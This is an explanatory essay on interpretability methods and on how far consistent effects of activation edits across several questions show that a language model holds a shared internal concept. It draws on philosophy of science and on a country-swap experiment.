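# Consistent effects across many downstream uses as evidence that an internal concept is real

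## What it means to edit a concept inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks. Much of its evidence comes from edits, also called interventions. A researcher pauses a model partway through a computation, changes some of the numbers inside it, lets the computation continue, and records how the output differs. If the edit was meant to turn one concept into another and the output changes to match, this suggests, but does not prove, that the model represents those concepts internally.

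The strength of that conclusion may depend on how many of the model's answers changed. Suppose an edit makes a language model complete "The capital of France is" with "Beijing". Many different edits could change that one answer. But if the same edit also makes the model give Chinese as the main language of France and Asia as its continent, three answers have changed together, as we would expect if something inside the model represented the country and the edit replaced it. It is hard to say how much this agreement strengthens the conclusion, and when it misleads.

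### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen, then computes a score for every token that could come next. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training.

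At each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in:

new h = h + attention output + MLP output

Here h is the residual stream at one position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the equation in this form, which leaves out a rescaling step. Since each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. An edit halfway through the model can therefore have wide effects. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 20 is still in the sum that layers 21, 22 and 23 receive, unless one of them cancels it.

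The attention output comes from many attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. For a given position, it assigns a weight to each of the other positions it can access, extracts information from each, and adds the weighted total to the stream. In "The capital of France is", attention has to carry information about France forward to the last word, where the model makes its prediction. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Barez and colleagues describe attention mainly as routing information, and MLP blocks as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

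A common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept such as "France" corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If v is the direction for France, the dot product v·h measures roughly how strongly France is present in the activation vector h, and adding more of v to h strengthens it. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, with known counterexamples in which a concept occupies a curved surface or several interacting subspaces.

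### The basic operations

Reading comes first. A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations while leaving the model itself alone:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

The researcher fits W and b on labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. A probe for France would learn from activations on sentences about France and sentences about other countries. Raw accuracy can overstate how well a probe detects a concept, because the probe may only memorise which words go with which labels. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* by training a control probe on random labels and subtracting its score from the original probe's.

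Steering adds a direction to the activation:

h → h + αv

A simple way to get a steering vector v for France is to average the activations on texts about France and subtract the average on comparable texts about other things. The number α sets the strength of the steering. A positive α pushes the output towards France and a negative one pushes it away.

A researcher can also remove a direction by projecting it out, a form of ablation:

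h → h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

The remainder is perpendicular to v, so anything that reads only along v now gets the same value for every input. If answers about France get worse, the removed part was contributing to them. If they stay the same, we can conclude less, because a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues note.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

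h(x) → h(x′)

The researcher runs the model on x′, say "The capital of China is", and saves the activation at some layer and position. The researcher then runs the model on x, "The capital of France is", and inserts the saved activation at the same place. The effect is the change in some score, such as the difference between the model's scores for "Paris" and "Beijing". A whole activation encodes much more than which country the prompt names, so researchers often copy only part of it. When a hypothesised causal model specifies which part should hold the concept, the copying is called an interchange intervention.

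The France and China example needs a slightly different edit, a concept swap. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes one for Anthropic's Claude models. Put the two country directions side by side in a matrix V. The edit computes c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V and c holds the amount of each direction in h, and then writes the two amounts back in exchanged order:

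h → h + V(c′ − c)

with c′ the exchanged pair. If h contained 3 units of France and 0.2 of China, it now contains 0.2 of France and 3 of China, and everything perpendicular to the two directions is as before. The edit takes no account of which question follows. If the France direction is what the model consults about the country, then one and the same swap should give China's capital, language and continent, which is what happened for this pair, though many other swaps in the same test failed.

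### Why a readable property may go unused

A successful probe shows that information about a property is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. According to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a common view was that linear probes reveal features the model uses, and that only more complex probes risk finding unused ones.

A probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use. An attention head begins by multiplying the residual stream h by matrices that shrink it from thousands of numbers to perhaps a hundred or so, which means each matrix must send many directions to zero. If all of them send a direction v to zero, then, ignoring rescaling, W(h + αv) = Wh for each matrix W and any α, so adding v doesn't change what the head does. A probe can still detect v, because the researcher chooses the probe's matrix to fit the labels. It can also pick up information left over from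 earlier processing that no later layer uses, or something merely correlated with the target, as word frequency is with part of speech.

Experiments support this. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on an ordinary dataset with models trained on a control dataset, where knowing a given linguistic property could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe could tell from a model's hidden state which of two things causes the other, but the model's yes-or-no answer in the same run failed to express it. How much a readable concept affects output also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that a concept's parent in a hierarchy was linearly readable in all four models it examined. Edits along the corresponding directions gave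 a fair amount of control over the word predictions of two Llama models, but often little over those of Qwen3 14B.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how far the directions a truth probe reads are also the ones that affect a model's answers. They applied a published probe to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer falsely. They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then ranked the directions by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The two top-100 lists had 12 directions in common. Removing directions that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing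 directions that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The difference was smaller on statements that had not been used in the ranking, at 12 percent against 8.5, so the probe's other directions did affect the answer, but less than their weight in the probe would suggest.

The mismatch also appears when researchers try to steer a model with directions found by a probe. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) strengthened directions from several methods and checked whether the matching concept appeared in the model's text. For simple concepts, probe directions did worse than directions taken from the model's output vocabulary. The researchers suspect that the probes had learned spurious correlations.

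### What "the concept is real" can mean

So the statement that a model "really has" the concept of France can mean at least three things:

- **Presence.** The activations contain information about whether the text concerns France.
- **Use.** At least one downstream computation depends on that information.
- **Sharing.** Many downstream computations read the same internal representation of France.

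In information theory, an internal state R contains information about a property z when their mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), is above zero. Here H measures uncertainty, so a value above zero means that knowing one tells you something about the other. Showing that the model uses this information requires an intervention. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a good probe supports the claim that the information is present, while a drop in performance after a researcher removes the information supports the claim that the model was using it for the task.

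When one edit changes many answers, those answers may all depend on the same internal variable. We can call this the shared-variable hypothesis. The philosopher Yetman (2025) gives a reason to care about it in *Representation in large language models*. On an earlier account, by Harding, a pattern of activity represents a property only relative to a single task. Yetman objects that this ignores most of what makes a representation useful. Having a map of Toronto should explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any other two points in the city. A representation of France that explained only answers about its capital would be like a map that worked for one journey. This argument is about what counts as a representation. It doesn't show that any given model has one, or require that it be a single vector.

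Testing an edit on one readout (the place where a researcher measures its effect) cannot show whether several computations share the same internal code. Suppose one model has a single code for France, which it uses to work out the capital, language and continent, while another has a separate code for each. A researcher replaces the code used for the capital with the corresponding code for China, and both models answer "Beijing". This shows that the capital computation uses the code, but not whether the other computations use it too. Asking about the language distinguishes the models, because the one with a single code answers "Chinese" and the one with three answers "French". An edit could also produce "Beijing" by raising that word's score directly, without changing anything that represents the country, and testing only the capital question would not reveal this.

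In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a steering vector that reliably shifts behaviour is a control handle. Calling it a variable in the model's own computation requires evidence that it is stable and reusable, for instance that its effects carry over to new kinds of input. They also reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed. That figure depends on reading verbs like "encodes" as causal, and they concede that researchers may use such verbs merely by convention.

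### How uses can differ

A use here is any downstream computation that draws on the concept. "Many uses" can mean different things, and an edit's effects can be consistent in one sense but not in another.

The mildest variation is in wording or format. "The capital of France is", "France's capital city is called" and a multiple-choice version all require the same fact. Barez and colleagues propose scoring consistency across paraphrases as one minus the ratio of the variance of the edit's effect to the mean squared effect. An edit with the same effect on every paraphrase scores 1, and one that works fully on half of them and not at all on the rest scores 0.5.

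Changing the question is a more demanding test, because capital, language and continent are separate facts about France. A vector that only made "Beijing" more likely would not be expected to produce "Asia".

The kind of task can also change. Naming the language of a passage and continuing it in the same language both depend on what the language is, but only the first requires the model to state it. A model might well use different mechanisms for the two tasks, even if it used a single vector to answer every question about the language.

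Finally, a researcher can keep the prompt fixed and look for the components that read the vector. This means finding which attention heads and MLP blocks respond to the edited direction, for example by changing the activation only along the connection into one of them. The number of components may not match the number of questions. The same few heads might carry country information to the last position for questions about capital, language and continent, so all three questions would test the same heads. A single question may also involve a dozen heads that all read the France direction.

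For any of these variations, the researcher has to decide in advance what the edit should leave unchanged. Barez and colleagues measure specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If the target is the question about France's capital and the controls are the questions about its language and continent, an edit that affects all three equally scores only one third, even though this is exactly the result the shared-variable hypothesis predicts. The controls therefore have to be questions unrelated to France, such as what the capital of Japan is.

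## Why agreement across uses counts as evidence, and how much

When one edit changes a model's answers about a country's capital, language and continent together, luck seems a poor explanation. This is an argument from coincidence, and its best-known example comes from *Microscopes*, a chapter of Hacking's 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. Hacking describes small dots, called dense bodies, that appear in blood platelets under a low-powered electron microscope. They might have been structures in the cell or artefacts of the instrument. Biologists mounted slices of platelet on a grid with a letter in each square, so that they could find the same spot under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The dots formed the same arrangement in both. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes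 of examining the pictures. The two instruments rely on unrelated physics, and Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" for both to keep producing the same false pattern.

Agreement of this kind shows that something is there without showing what it is. Hacking points out that the biologists didn't need any idea what dense bodies were to conclude that they were real. Similarly, a swap that changes capital, language and continent together may act on something those answers share, but that something could be a loose topic such as "things to do with China" rather than the country under discussion. Hacking also accepts that agreement between instruments is an excellent reason to call a structure real, but not a conclusive one.

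Wimsatt (1981) makes the general argument in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. A result is robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it. If each of m methods has a probability p of misleading us, and their failures are independent, the probability that all of them mislead us is pᵐ. With p = 0.1 and four methods, that is one in ten thousand.

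The calculation depends entirely on independence, and Wimsatt describes a case where experts wrongly assumed it. Group selection is the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps whole groups survive. By the late 1970s biologists had published a dozen mathematical models of it, and almost all of them implied that it would rarely matter in nature. Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found it strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction. When he went back to the twelve models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five. The models agreed because they contained the same mistakes, and a common artefact makes a set of readouts agree in the same way.

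An edit tested on several questions is more exposed to this problem than the dots in the platelets were. A country swap uses the same two vectors, at the same layers of the same model, whether the question is about the capital or the language, so any flaw in the vectors is present in every test. To get closer to Hacking's case, a researcher would have to vary the edit as well. For instance, they could derive the France direction once from average activations and once from the model's output vocabulary, then check that both versions change the same answers.

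### Separating the concept from the method

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) observe that every test score reflects both the trait it is meant to measure and the method of measuring it. They therefore ask for both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring one trait agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits do not agree too closely. Checking both requires measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and tabulating the correlations between every pair of measurements.

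One of their examples shows how much agreement a method can create by itself. In interviews, people's attitudes towards their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64, which looks like evidence for a general attitude towards authority. The same people had also filled in a checklist of descriptive traits. Attitude to father in the interview correlated at 0.19 with attitude to boss on the checklist, and the reverse pairing gave 0.08. Even the two measures of attitude to the boss didn't correlate with each other (−0.10). Much of the original 0.64 therefore seems to have come from the interview method.

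A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests meant to measure something else. Campbell and Fiske rearranged data from a 1936 study of a social intelligence test, which had separate parts for memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The parts correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31, and each correlated at least as well with the matching part of an ordinary mental alertness test (0.31, 0.48 and 0.47). The results therefore gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

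The same reasoning applies to edits. A country swap and an occupation swap could each be tested on questions about countries and occupations, in both free-text and multiple-choice form. The convergent part of the test is that the country swap should change the country answers in both formats. It should also change them much more than it changes occupation answers in the same format. If it alters every multiple-choice answer, including those about occupations, the effect comes from the format rather than the country.

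Campbell and Fiske consider agreement between two clearly distinct methods a sufficient minimum for convergence. No number of comparisons can fully establish discrimination, because a researcher can only show that a trait differs from the other traits in the study. Similarly, an edit that leaves Japan's capital and people's occupations unchanged might still alter something nobody tested.

### Whether representing requires many uses

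So far, we have treated breadth of use as evidence for a shared representation. Some philosophers think use, or breadth of use, is part of what makes something a representation, and they disagree about how much is necessary.

Harding's account in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which Yetman criticised for tying representation to a single task, requires the least breadth. Harding defines a task as a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is, so a code that the model uses only when answering questions about capitals can represent the country for that task. Besides requiring that the information be present and used, the account requires that the pattern of activations could in principle be wrong. Harding's example is a language model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes"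 for a verb. *Language Models as Models of Language* suggests testing for such an error by editing the activations towards the correct label. If the model's performance improves, this is evidence that it had been misrepresenting the word.

Stephen Stich's 1978 paper *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* distinguishes beliefs by how widely they can be used in reasoning. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, given suitable other beliefs, almost any belief can help a person reach almost any conclusion. The information the brain uses to process speech has much narrower uses. Suppose your language system stores a rule of grammar, and you also believe that if this rule holds, a certain linguist is mistaken. You won't conclude that the linguist is mistaken, as you probably would if you believed the rule, because the stored rule is available for parsing sentences and little else. Stich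 doesn't deny that the stored rule is real or that it has effects. On this view, an internal code for France that affected only one kind of answer would be more like the grammar rule than a belief.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) applies related ideas to how language models represent truth. It proposes four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence includes giving the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity means that the same internal code, read in the same way, works across subjects as different as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. If the model represented truth as a direction but reversed it for some subjects, that would count against uniformity.

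Their standard of use covers more than answering "true" or "false". They describe a hypothetical edit that pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out into the rain instead of an umbrella, the edit has affected its advice as well as its verdict on the sentence. This is hard to test in general, since a model's output depends on its aims as well as its beliefs. A model trying to deceive someone would also benefit from accurate beliefs, but it would say different things than an honest one.

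The existing evidence on uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that separated true from false statements with more than 80 percent accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. They also cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that a model could keep track of truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth. They describe uniformity as partly a practical requirement, since researchers could do little with a code they had to find afresh for every sentence.

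These accounts mostly concern different claims. Harding's conditions could hold for a concept with only one use, but a claim that the model has something like a belief about France needs evidence from several uses.

### Rivals to a shared variable

Suppose the swap from France to China gives "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". The shared-variable hypothesis explains this result, but so do at least four other explanations. Testing more questions helps rule out some of these alternatives much more than others.

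The edit may make the answers more likely directly, without changing anything that represents the country. If the China direction raises the scores of words associated with China, "Beijing" will become more likely after a question about a capital and "Chinese" after a question about a language, because the model already gives higher scores to words that fit each question. The next section describes checks for this.

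It may instead move a bundle of separate codes. Suppose the model has three perpendicular directions, u₁ for choosing the capital, u₂ for the language and u₃ for the continent, and the edit adds all of them:

v = u₁ + u₂ + u₃

A component that reads only the capital code then computes

u₁·(h + v) = u₁·h + ‖u₁‖²

The other two terms vanish because the directions are perpendicular, so the component responds exactly as if the researcher had added u₁ alone. The same holds for the other two components, so all three answers change even though they share no code. Edits like this are easy to make by accident, because a vector built from average activations on texts about a country picks up everything that distinguishes those texts. Asking a fourth question doesn't help if the vector also contains a fourth code, but splitting the edit into its parts would. If adding u₁ alone changes only the answer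 about the capital, the codes are separate.

General disruption is a plausible alternative explanation mainly when the measure is crude. An edit that damages the model can stop it from producing "Paris", "French" and "Europe", and a researcher who counts only lost answers will see three consistent effects. Damage is much less likely to produce "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia" in the right places. As with steering vectors, comparing the edit with random directions and testing different strengths helps to measure how much disruption contributes.

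Finally, the edit may open a pathway that the model does not normally use. Editing can produce activations unlike any that ordinary text produces, and later layers may respond to them in ways they normally don't. Several answers could then change to match the edit even though the model normally works them out by another route. Testing more questions does little to rule this out, because one abnormal pathway can affect the answers to many of them. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that edit activations, makes the related point that an effective edit at some layer or attention head doesn't prove that the concept resides there. The section on learned subspaces returns to these dormant pathways.

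### How much each extra use adds

A small calculation shows how a shared flaw limits the value of agreement. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose that if the concept is shared, all n uses follow the edit with probability 0.8. If it is not shared, there is a probability a that a common artefact moves all of them anyway. Without such an artefact, each use follows by chance with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the result is if the concept is shared than if it is not, is then

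Bayes factor = 0.8 / (a + (1 − a) · 0.1ⁿ)

| Uses that all follow the edit | Bayes factor, a = 0.1 | Bayes factor, a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 40 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 79 |
| No limit | 8 | 80 |

With a = 0.1, going from one use to two nearly doubles the strength of the evidence. Going from two to four adds less than a tenth, and even a thousand uses would not take it past 8. If the concept isn't shared and the first answer has followed the edit, the chance that the artefact is at work is 53 percent, so the second answer will follow with a probability of 57 percent, not 10. If it does, the chance of an artefact rises to 92 percent and the third answer will follow 93 percent of the time. We should therefore expect a third success whether or not the concept is shared.

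A control that reduces a from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the figure for four uses from 8 to about 79. Someone who was initially 20 percent confident that the concept was shared would end up about 67 percent confident without the control and 95 percent confident with it. One use with the control gives exactly as much evidence as two without it. More uses help only until a common artefact becomes the most likely reason the answers would agree if the concept were not shared. With these numbers, that happens after about one use if a is 0.1, two if it is 0.01 and three if it is 0.001.

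The example favors tests with many uses because it keeps the probability of complete success at 0.8 however many uses there are. In practice, each extra question is another chance for something unrelated to go wrong. The bigger problem is that nobody knows the value of a for a real edit, so researchers have to judge it from how they made the edit and which controls they ran.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how researchers chose the edit. Soler, in *The Solidity of Scientific Achievements*, discusses Gargamelle, a 1970s particle physics experiment in which three lines of evidence agreed only after physicists did further work to bring them together. Soler argues that the more scientists adjust their results to one another, the less miraculous the final agreement is. With edits, the adjustment is usually a search over layers and strengths. If each setting has a one in a hundred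 chance of making two unrelated answers both follow the edit by luck, a researcher who tries fifty independent settings will find at least one such agreement about 40 percent of the time. Choosing the setting on one group of questions and testing it on another avoids counting this lucky agreement as evidence.

### Which uses to add, and when variety fails

If the number of uses matters less than it first appears, a researcher needs another way to choose which ones to test. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, proposes that a new test adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier tests did not. In such a test, we should expect the result to recur if the favoured hypothesis is true and to disappear if the rival is true.

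Schupbach's main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed it in pollen from one plant and thought it might come from that pollen's unusual shape, but he found the same motion in pollen of other shapes. It might still have come from some vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, and those moved as well. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. Moving molecules in the liquid turned out to be jostling the particles. Many of these experiments were nearly identical and would have shared most sources of error. Schupbach argues that each was still useful because it ruled out a particular rival explanation, so statistical independence is the wrong measure of variety.

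If an edit is meant to replace France with China inside a model, testing it on five paraphrases of "The capital of France is" adds little evidence once it is clear that the exact wording doesn't matter. Even if the edit also changes the answer about the country's language, it could just be promoting China-related words in general. Asking whether more than a billion people live in the country is a better test of that, because the answer should change from "no" to "yes", and "yes" has no special connection with China. The edit could still pass all these tests by changing a bundle of separate codes, and the researcher has to split the edit to check for that.

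The Bayesian literature on varied evidence gives another reason not to count uses. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that when instruments are not fully reliable, two results from one instrument can support a hypothesis more than two results from two independent instruments, even though the opposite seems intuitive. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann compare this kind of repetition with other strategies, such as testing several consequences of the hypothesis or calibrating the instrument.

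Another invented example shows how repeating a test with one instrument can give stronger evidence than using two. Suppose an instrument has a 10 percent chance of being reliable, and a reliable instrument is always right. An unreliable one gives a positive result at random one time in ten, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two positive results from one such instrument favour the hypothesis by about 12 to 1, while one positive result from each of two instruments favours it by only about 4.5 to 1. The repeated positives are evidence that the instrument is reliable, because an unreliable one would rarely give two in a row.

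The conclusion changes if unreliable instruments are biased instead of random. Suppose one unreliable instrument in ten is stuck on "positive" and the rest are stuck on "negative". Two positives from the same instrument now favour the hypothesis by only about 2 to 1, because a stuck instrument would give the same reading twice whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two positives from separate instruments still favour it by 4.5 to 1. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) showed that treating unreliable sources as systematically biased restores the advantage of variety, though new difficulties arise when sources are only partly independent.

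Later results don't support a simple rule. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* found that variety can fail to help no matter how likely the sources are to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* used a more realistic model, in which reliable instruments make random errors and biased ones are not completely predictable. Variety still failed to help in some cases, but in considerably fewer than in the earlier models.

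A flawed edit tends to err the same way each time, like a stuck instrument, rather than at random. It uses the same vectors on every question, so if they promote China-related words on one question, they will probably do so on the next. Testing one edit on many questions is therefore good at ruling out luck but much worse at ruling out a flaw in the edit. Testing a second edit, made in a different way, helps check for such a flaw.

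### What a failure on one use implies

Suppose the swap gives "Beijing" but the model still names French as the language. This result counts mainly against the claim that the two answers share an internal representation, and less against the claim that the edit acted on a real concept.

Three possibilities start out equally likely. The model has a code for the country that it uses to answer both questions, it has one that it uses only for the capital question, or the edited direction is not a code for the country at all. In another set of invented numbers, an answer follows the edit with probability 0.9 if it depends on the code and 0.1 if it doesn't. The table shows how the probability of each possibility changes after each of the two results.

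| | At the start | Capital follows | Language then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions read the code | 33% | 47% | 9% |
| Only the capital question reads it | 33% | 47% | 82% |
| No country code | 33% | 5% | 9% |

The failure lowers the probability of a shared code from 47 percent to 9, but the probability that some country code exists, shared or local, falls only from 95 percent to 91.

Real things often fail to appear under some methods. Hacking notes that dense bodies do not show up under every technique. Wimsatt gives an example from pictures of Mars. To remove noise, scientists combined many images and kept only what recurred in the same place. This brought out the surface of the planet but erased its moon Deimos, which was in a different place each time. The scientists knew that Deimos was there, so they adjusted the procedure until it reappeared. Testing for the same effect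 everywhere can likewise miss something real whose effects vary.

Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two methods disagree: both methods may be inadequate, one may not measure the trait, or the trait may not be a single thing. Each has a counterpart here. The swap may have been too weak to work on either question. The language question may be a poor readout, for instance because the model doesn't reliably answer it correctly even without an edit, or because the heads that answer it read the country at an earlier layer than the one the researcher changed. Or the model may keep separate codes for the two questions. Only the last explanation counts against a shared code. A researcher can test the others by asking the question without an edit, by editing earlier layers, and by inserting the whole activation from a prompt about China to see whether the answer can change at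 all.

Some failures do count against a concept's existence. Early electron microscope pictures of bacteria showed bag-shaped membranes called mesosomes. As Schupbach recounts, biologists concluded that these were artefacts after finding that they appeared only when samples were prepared in certain ways. The method varied while the bacteria stayed the same. The equivalent for an edit would be a swap that gives "Beijing" at one strength and with one prompt template, but fails after a small change to either, even though the question is still about the capital. If the swap changes the capital under every reasonable setting but never changes the language, a local code for the country is the better explanation.

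## One concept swap tested on many questions

The swap between France and China comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They applied the same kind of swap to countries, months, animals and numbers, and asked several questions about each. This tests the shared-variable hypothesis directly, because the edit stays the same while the question changes.

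### A vector for every word

Swapping two concepts requires a direction for each. Gurnee and colleagues find these directions with a method they call the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in the middle of the model affects its later output.

Suppose we nudge the residual stream slightly at layer ℓ and token position t, and let the model finish its computation. The final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones will also change slightly. For a small enough nudge, we can find the change at a position t′ by multiplying the nudge by a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian:

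change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · change in h_ℓ,t

The Jacobian depends on the prompt. In "The capital of France is", a nudge towards France should make "Paris" more likely, because this prompt asks for a capital. The researchers want the part of the effect that doesn't depend on what a particular prompt asks. They therefore average the Jacobian over a thousand passages of text, and over all pairs of positions where t′ is the same as t or later:

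J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This gives one matrix for each layer. To get word scores, the model multiplies its final vector by another matrix, which has one row for every token in its vocabulary. If u is the row for "France", the lens vector for France at layer ℓ is

v_France = J_ℓᵀ u_France

On average across many contexts, adding this vector to the residual stream makes the model more likely to say "France" at that point or later.

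The only effect built into the vector is on the word "France". The procedure doesn't refer to capitals, languages or continents, so every question about the country is a real test. If the researchers had picked a vector because it changed the answer about the capital, its success on that question would show little. They still had to choose which layers to edit and how strongly.

J-space is their name for the activations that a few of these vectors, typically up to 25, can produce when added together with positive weights. The J-space component accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. The section on heads and layers covers whether an unusually large number of the model's parts read it.

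These lens vectors are the columns of V in the swap formula from the first section, h → h + V(c′ − c), which exchanges the amounts of the two concepts. The formula uses the pseudoinverse V⁺ to measure those amounts because the vectors for related words overlap. If v_France and v_China each have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.5, the activation h = 3v_France has a dot product of 1.5 with v_China, even though it contains no v_China. The pseudoinverse gives the correct amounts, 3 for France and 0 for China.

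Multiplying out the formula shows how large the edit is:

V(c′ − c) = (c_France − c_China)(v_China − v_France)

With 3 units of France and 0.2 of China, the swap removes 2.8 units of France and adds 2.8 of China. With only 0.3 units of France, it would remove and add only 0.1. The size of the edit depends on how strongly the original concept was present, which helps explain where the swaps failed.

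### The 192 trials

Each of the four categories had four concepts and four questions. For countries, the questions included ones about the capital, language and continent. Swapping each concept for each of the other three gives 12 swaps per category, and testing every swap on four questions gives 48 trials per category and 192 in total. The researchers applied each swap at every token position across a band of middle layers, without adjusting it for the question. They counted a trial as a success if the answer for the new concept became the model's top prediction.

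This happened in 76 of the 192 trials, or 40 percent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the count to 101, or 53 percent. But in the example above, doubling would remove 5.6 units of France from an activation that had only 3, leaving −2.6, which ordinary text might never produce. The extra 25 successes are therefore more likely to involve a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. Month swaps sometimes worked, and animal swaps rarely did. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept, but the answer for the new concept often ranked higher than before, though still below the original answer.

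Gurnee and colleagues found that they could predict a swap's success from "workspace loading", the cosine similarity between the unedited residual stream and the lens vector of the original concept, averaged over the positions where the prompt names the concept and where the model answers. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for "three" or "four".

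Part of this relationship follows from the formula. When the original concept is barely present along its lens vector, the swap barely changes the activation, so we would expect the swap to fail whether or not the four questions share a code. The number swaps failed on every question, including all those where a local code would have been enough for the swap to work. These edits seem to have been too weak to work, so they are little evidence about whether the questions share a code. Repeating the test with an edit of the same size for every concept would show how much of the difference between categories remains.

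### How many swaps passed all four questions

Each of the 76 successes is one swap working on one question. The relevant figure for the shared-variable hypothesis is how often one swap changed all four answers, which can't be calculated from the overall success rate. A 40 percent rate could mean that 40 percent of swaps work on every question and the rest work on none. It could also mean that each swap succeeds on each question independently with a probability of 0.4, in which case only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 percent, of swaps would work on all four.

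The paper's appendix shows the outcome of each trial in a grid, but it doesn't report how often a single swap changed all four answers. The totals imply that between 6 and 18 of the 48 swaps did. The 12 country swaps had 42 successes and 6 failures. If each failure fell on a different swap, 6 swaps changed all four answers. If the failures fell on only two swaps, the fewest possible, 10 did. Months and animals had 34 successes between them, so at most 8 of their swaps changed all four answers, and none of the number swaps did.

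Both of the simple explanations are therefore wrong. If swaps worked on all questions or none, there would have been 19 complete passes, and if every trial had the same independent chance of success, we would expect about one. But the excess over one mostly reflects the difference between categories. Country trials succeeded at a rate of 0.875, and independent trials at that rate would produce about seven complete passes out of 12, well inside the range of 6 to 10. The totals don't show whether the six failures came from one difficult question, a badly chosen pair of countries or neither. If they all came from one question, that question might draw on a different code. If they came from one pair, the problem would more likely be the vectors for those countries.

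For countries, at least half of the swaps changed the answers to all four questions without being adjusted between questions. This is good evidence that the swaps didn't work by luck or by changing a code used for only one question. For the other categories, the published totals are consistent with every swap failing on at least one of the four questions.

### Concepts that the prompt never names

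In all these trials, the prompt named the original concept, and the edit covered the position of that word. Replacing "France" with "China" in the middle layers might therefore be much like changing the word in the prompt. Several questions would still share a representation, but it might only represent a word the model had just read.

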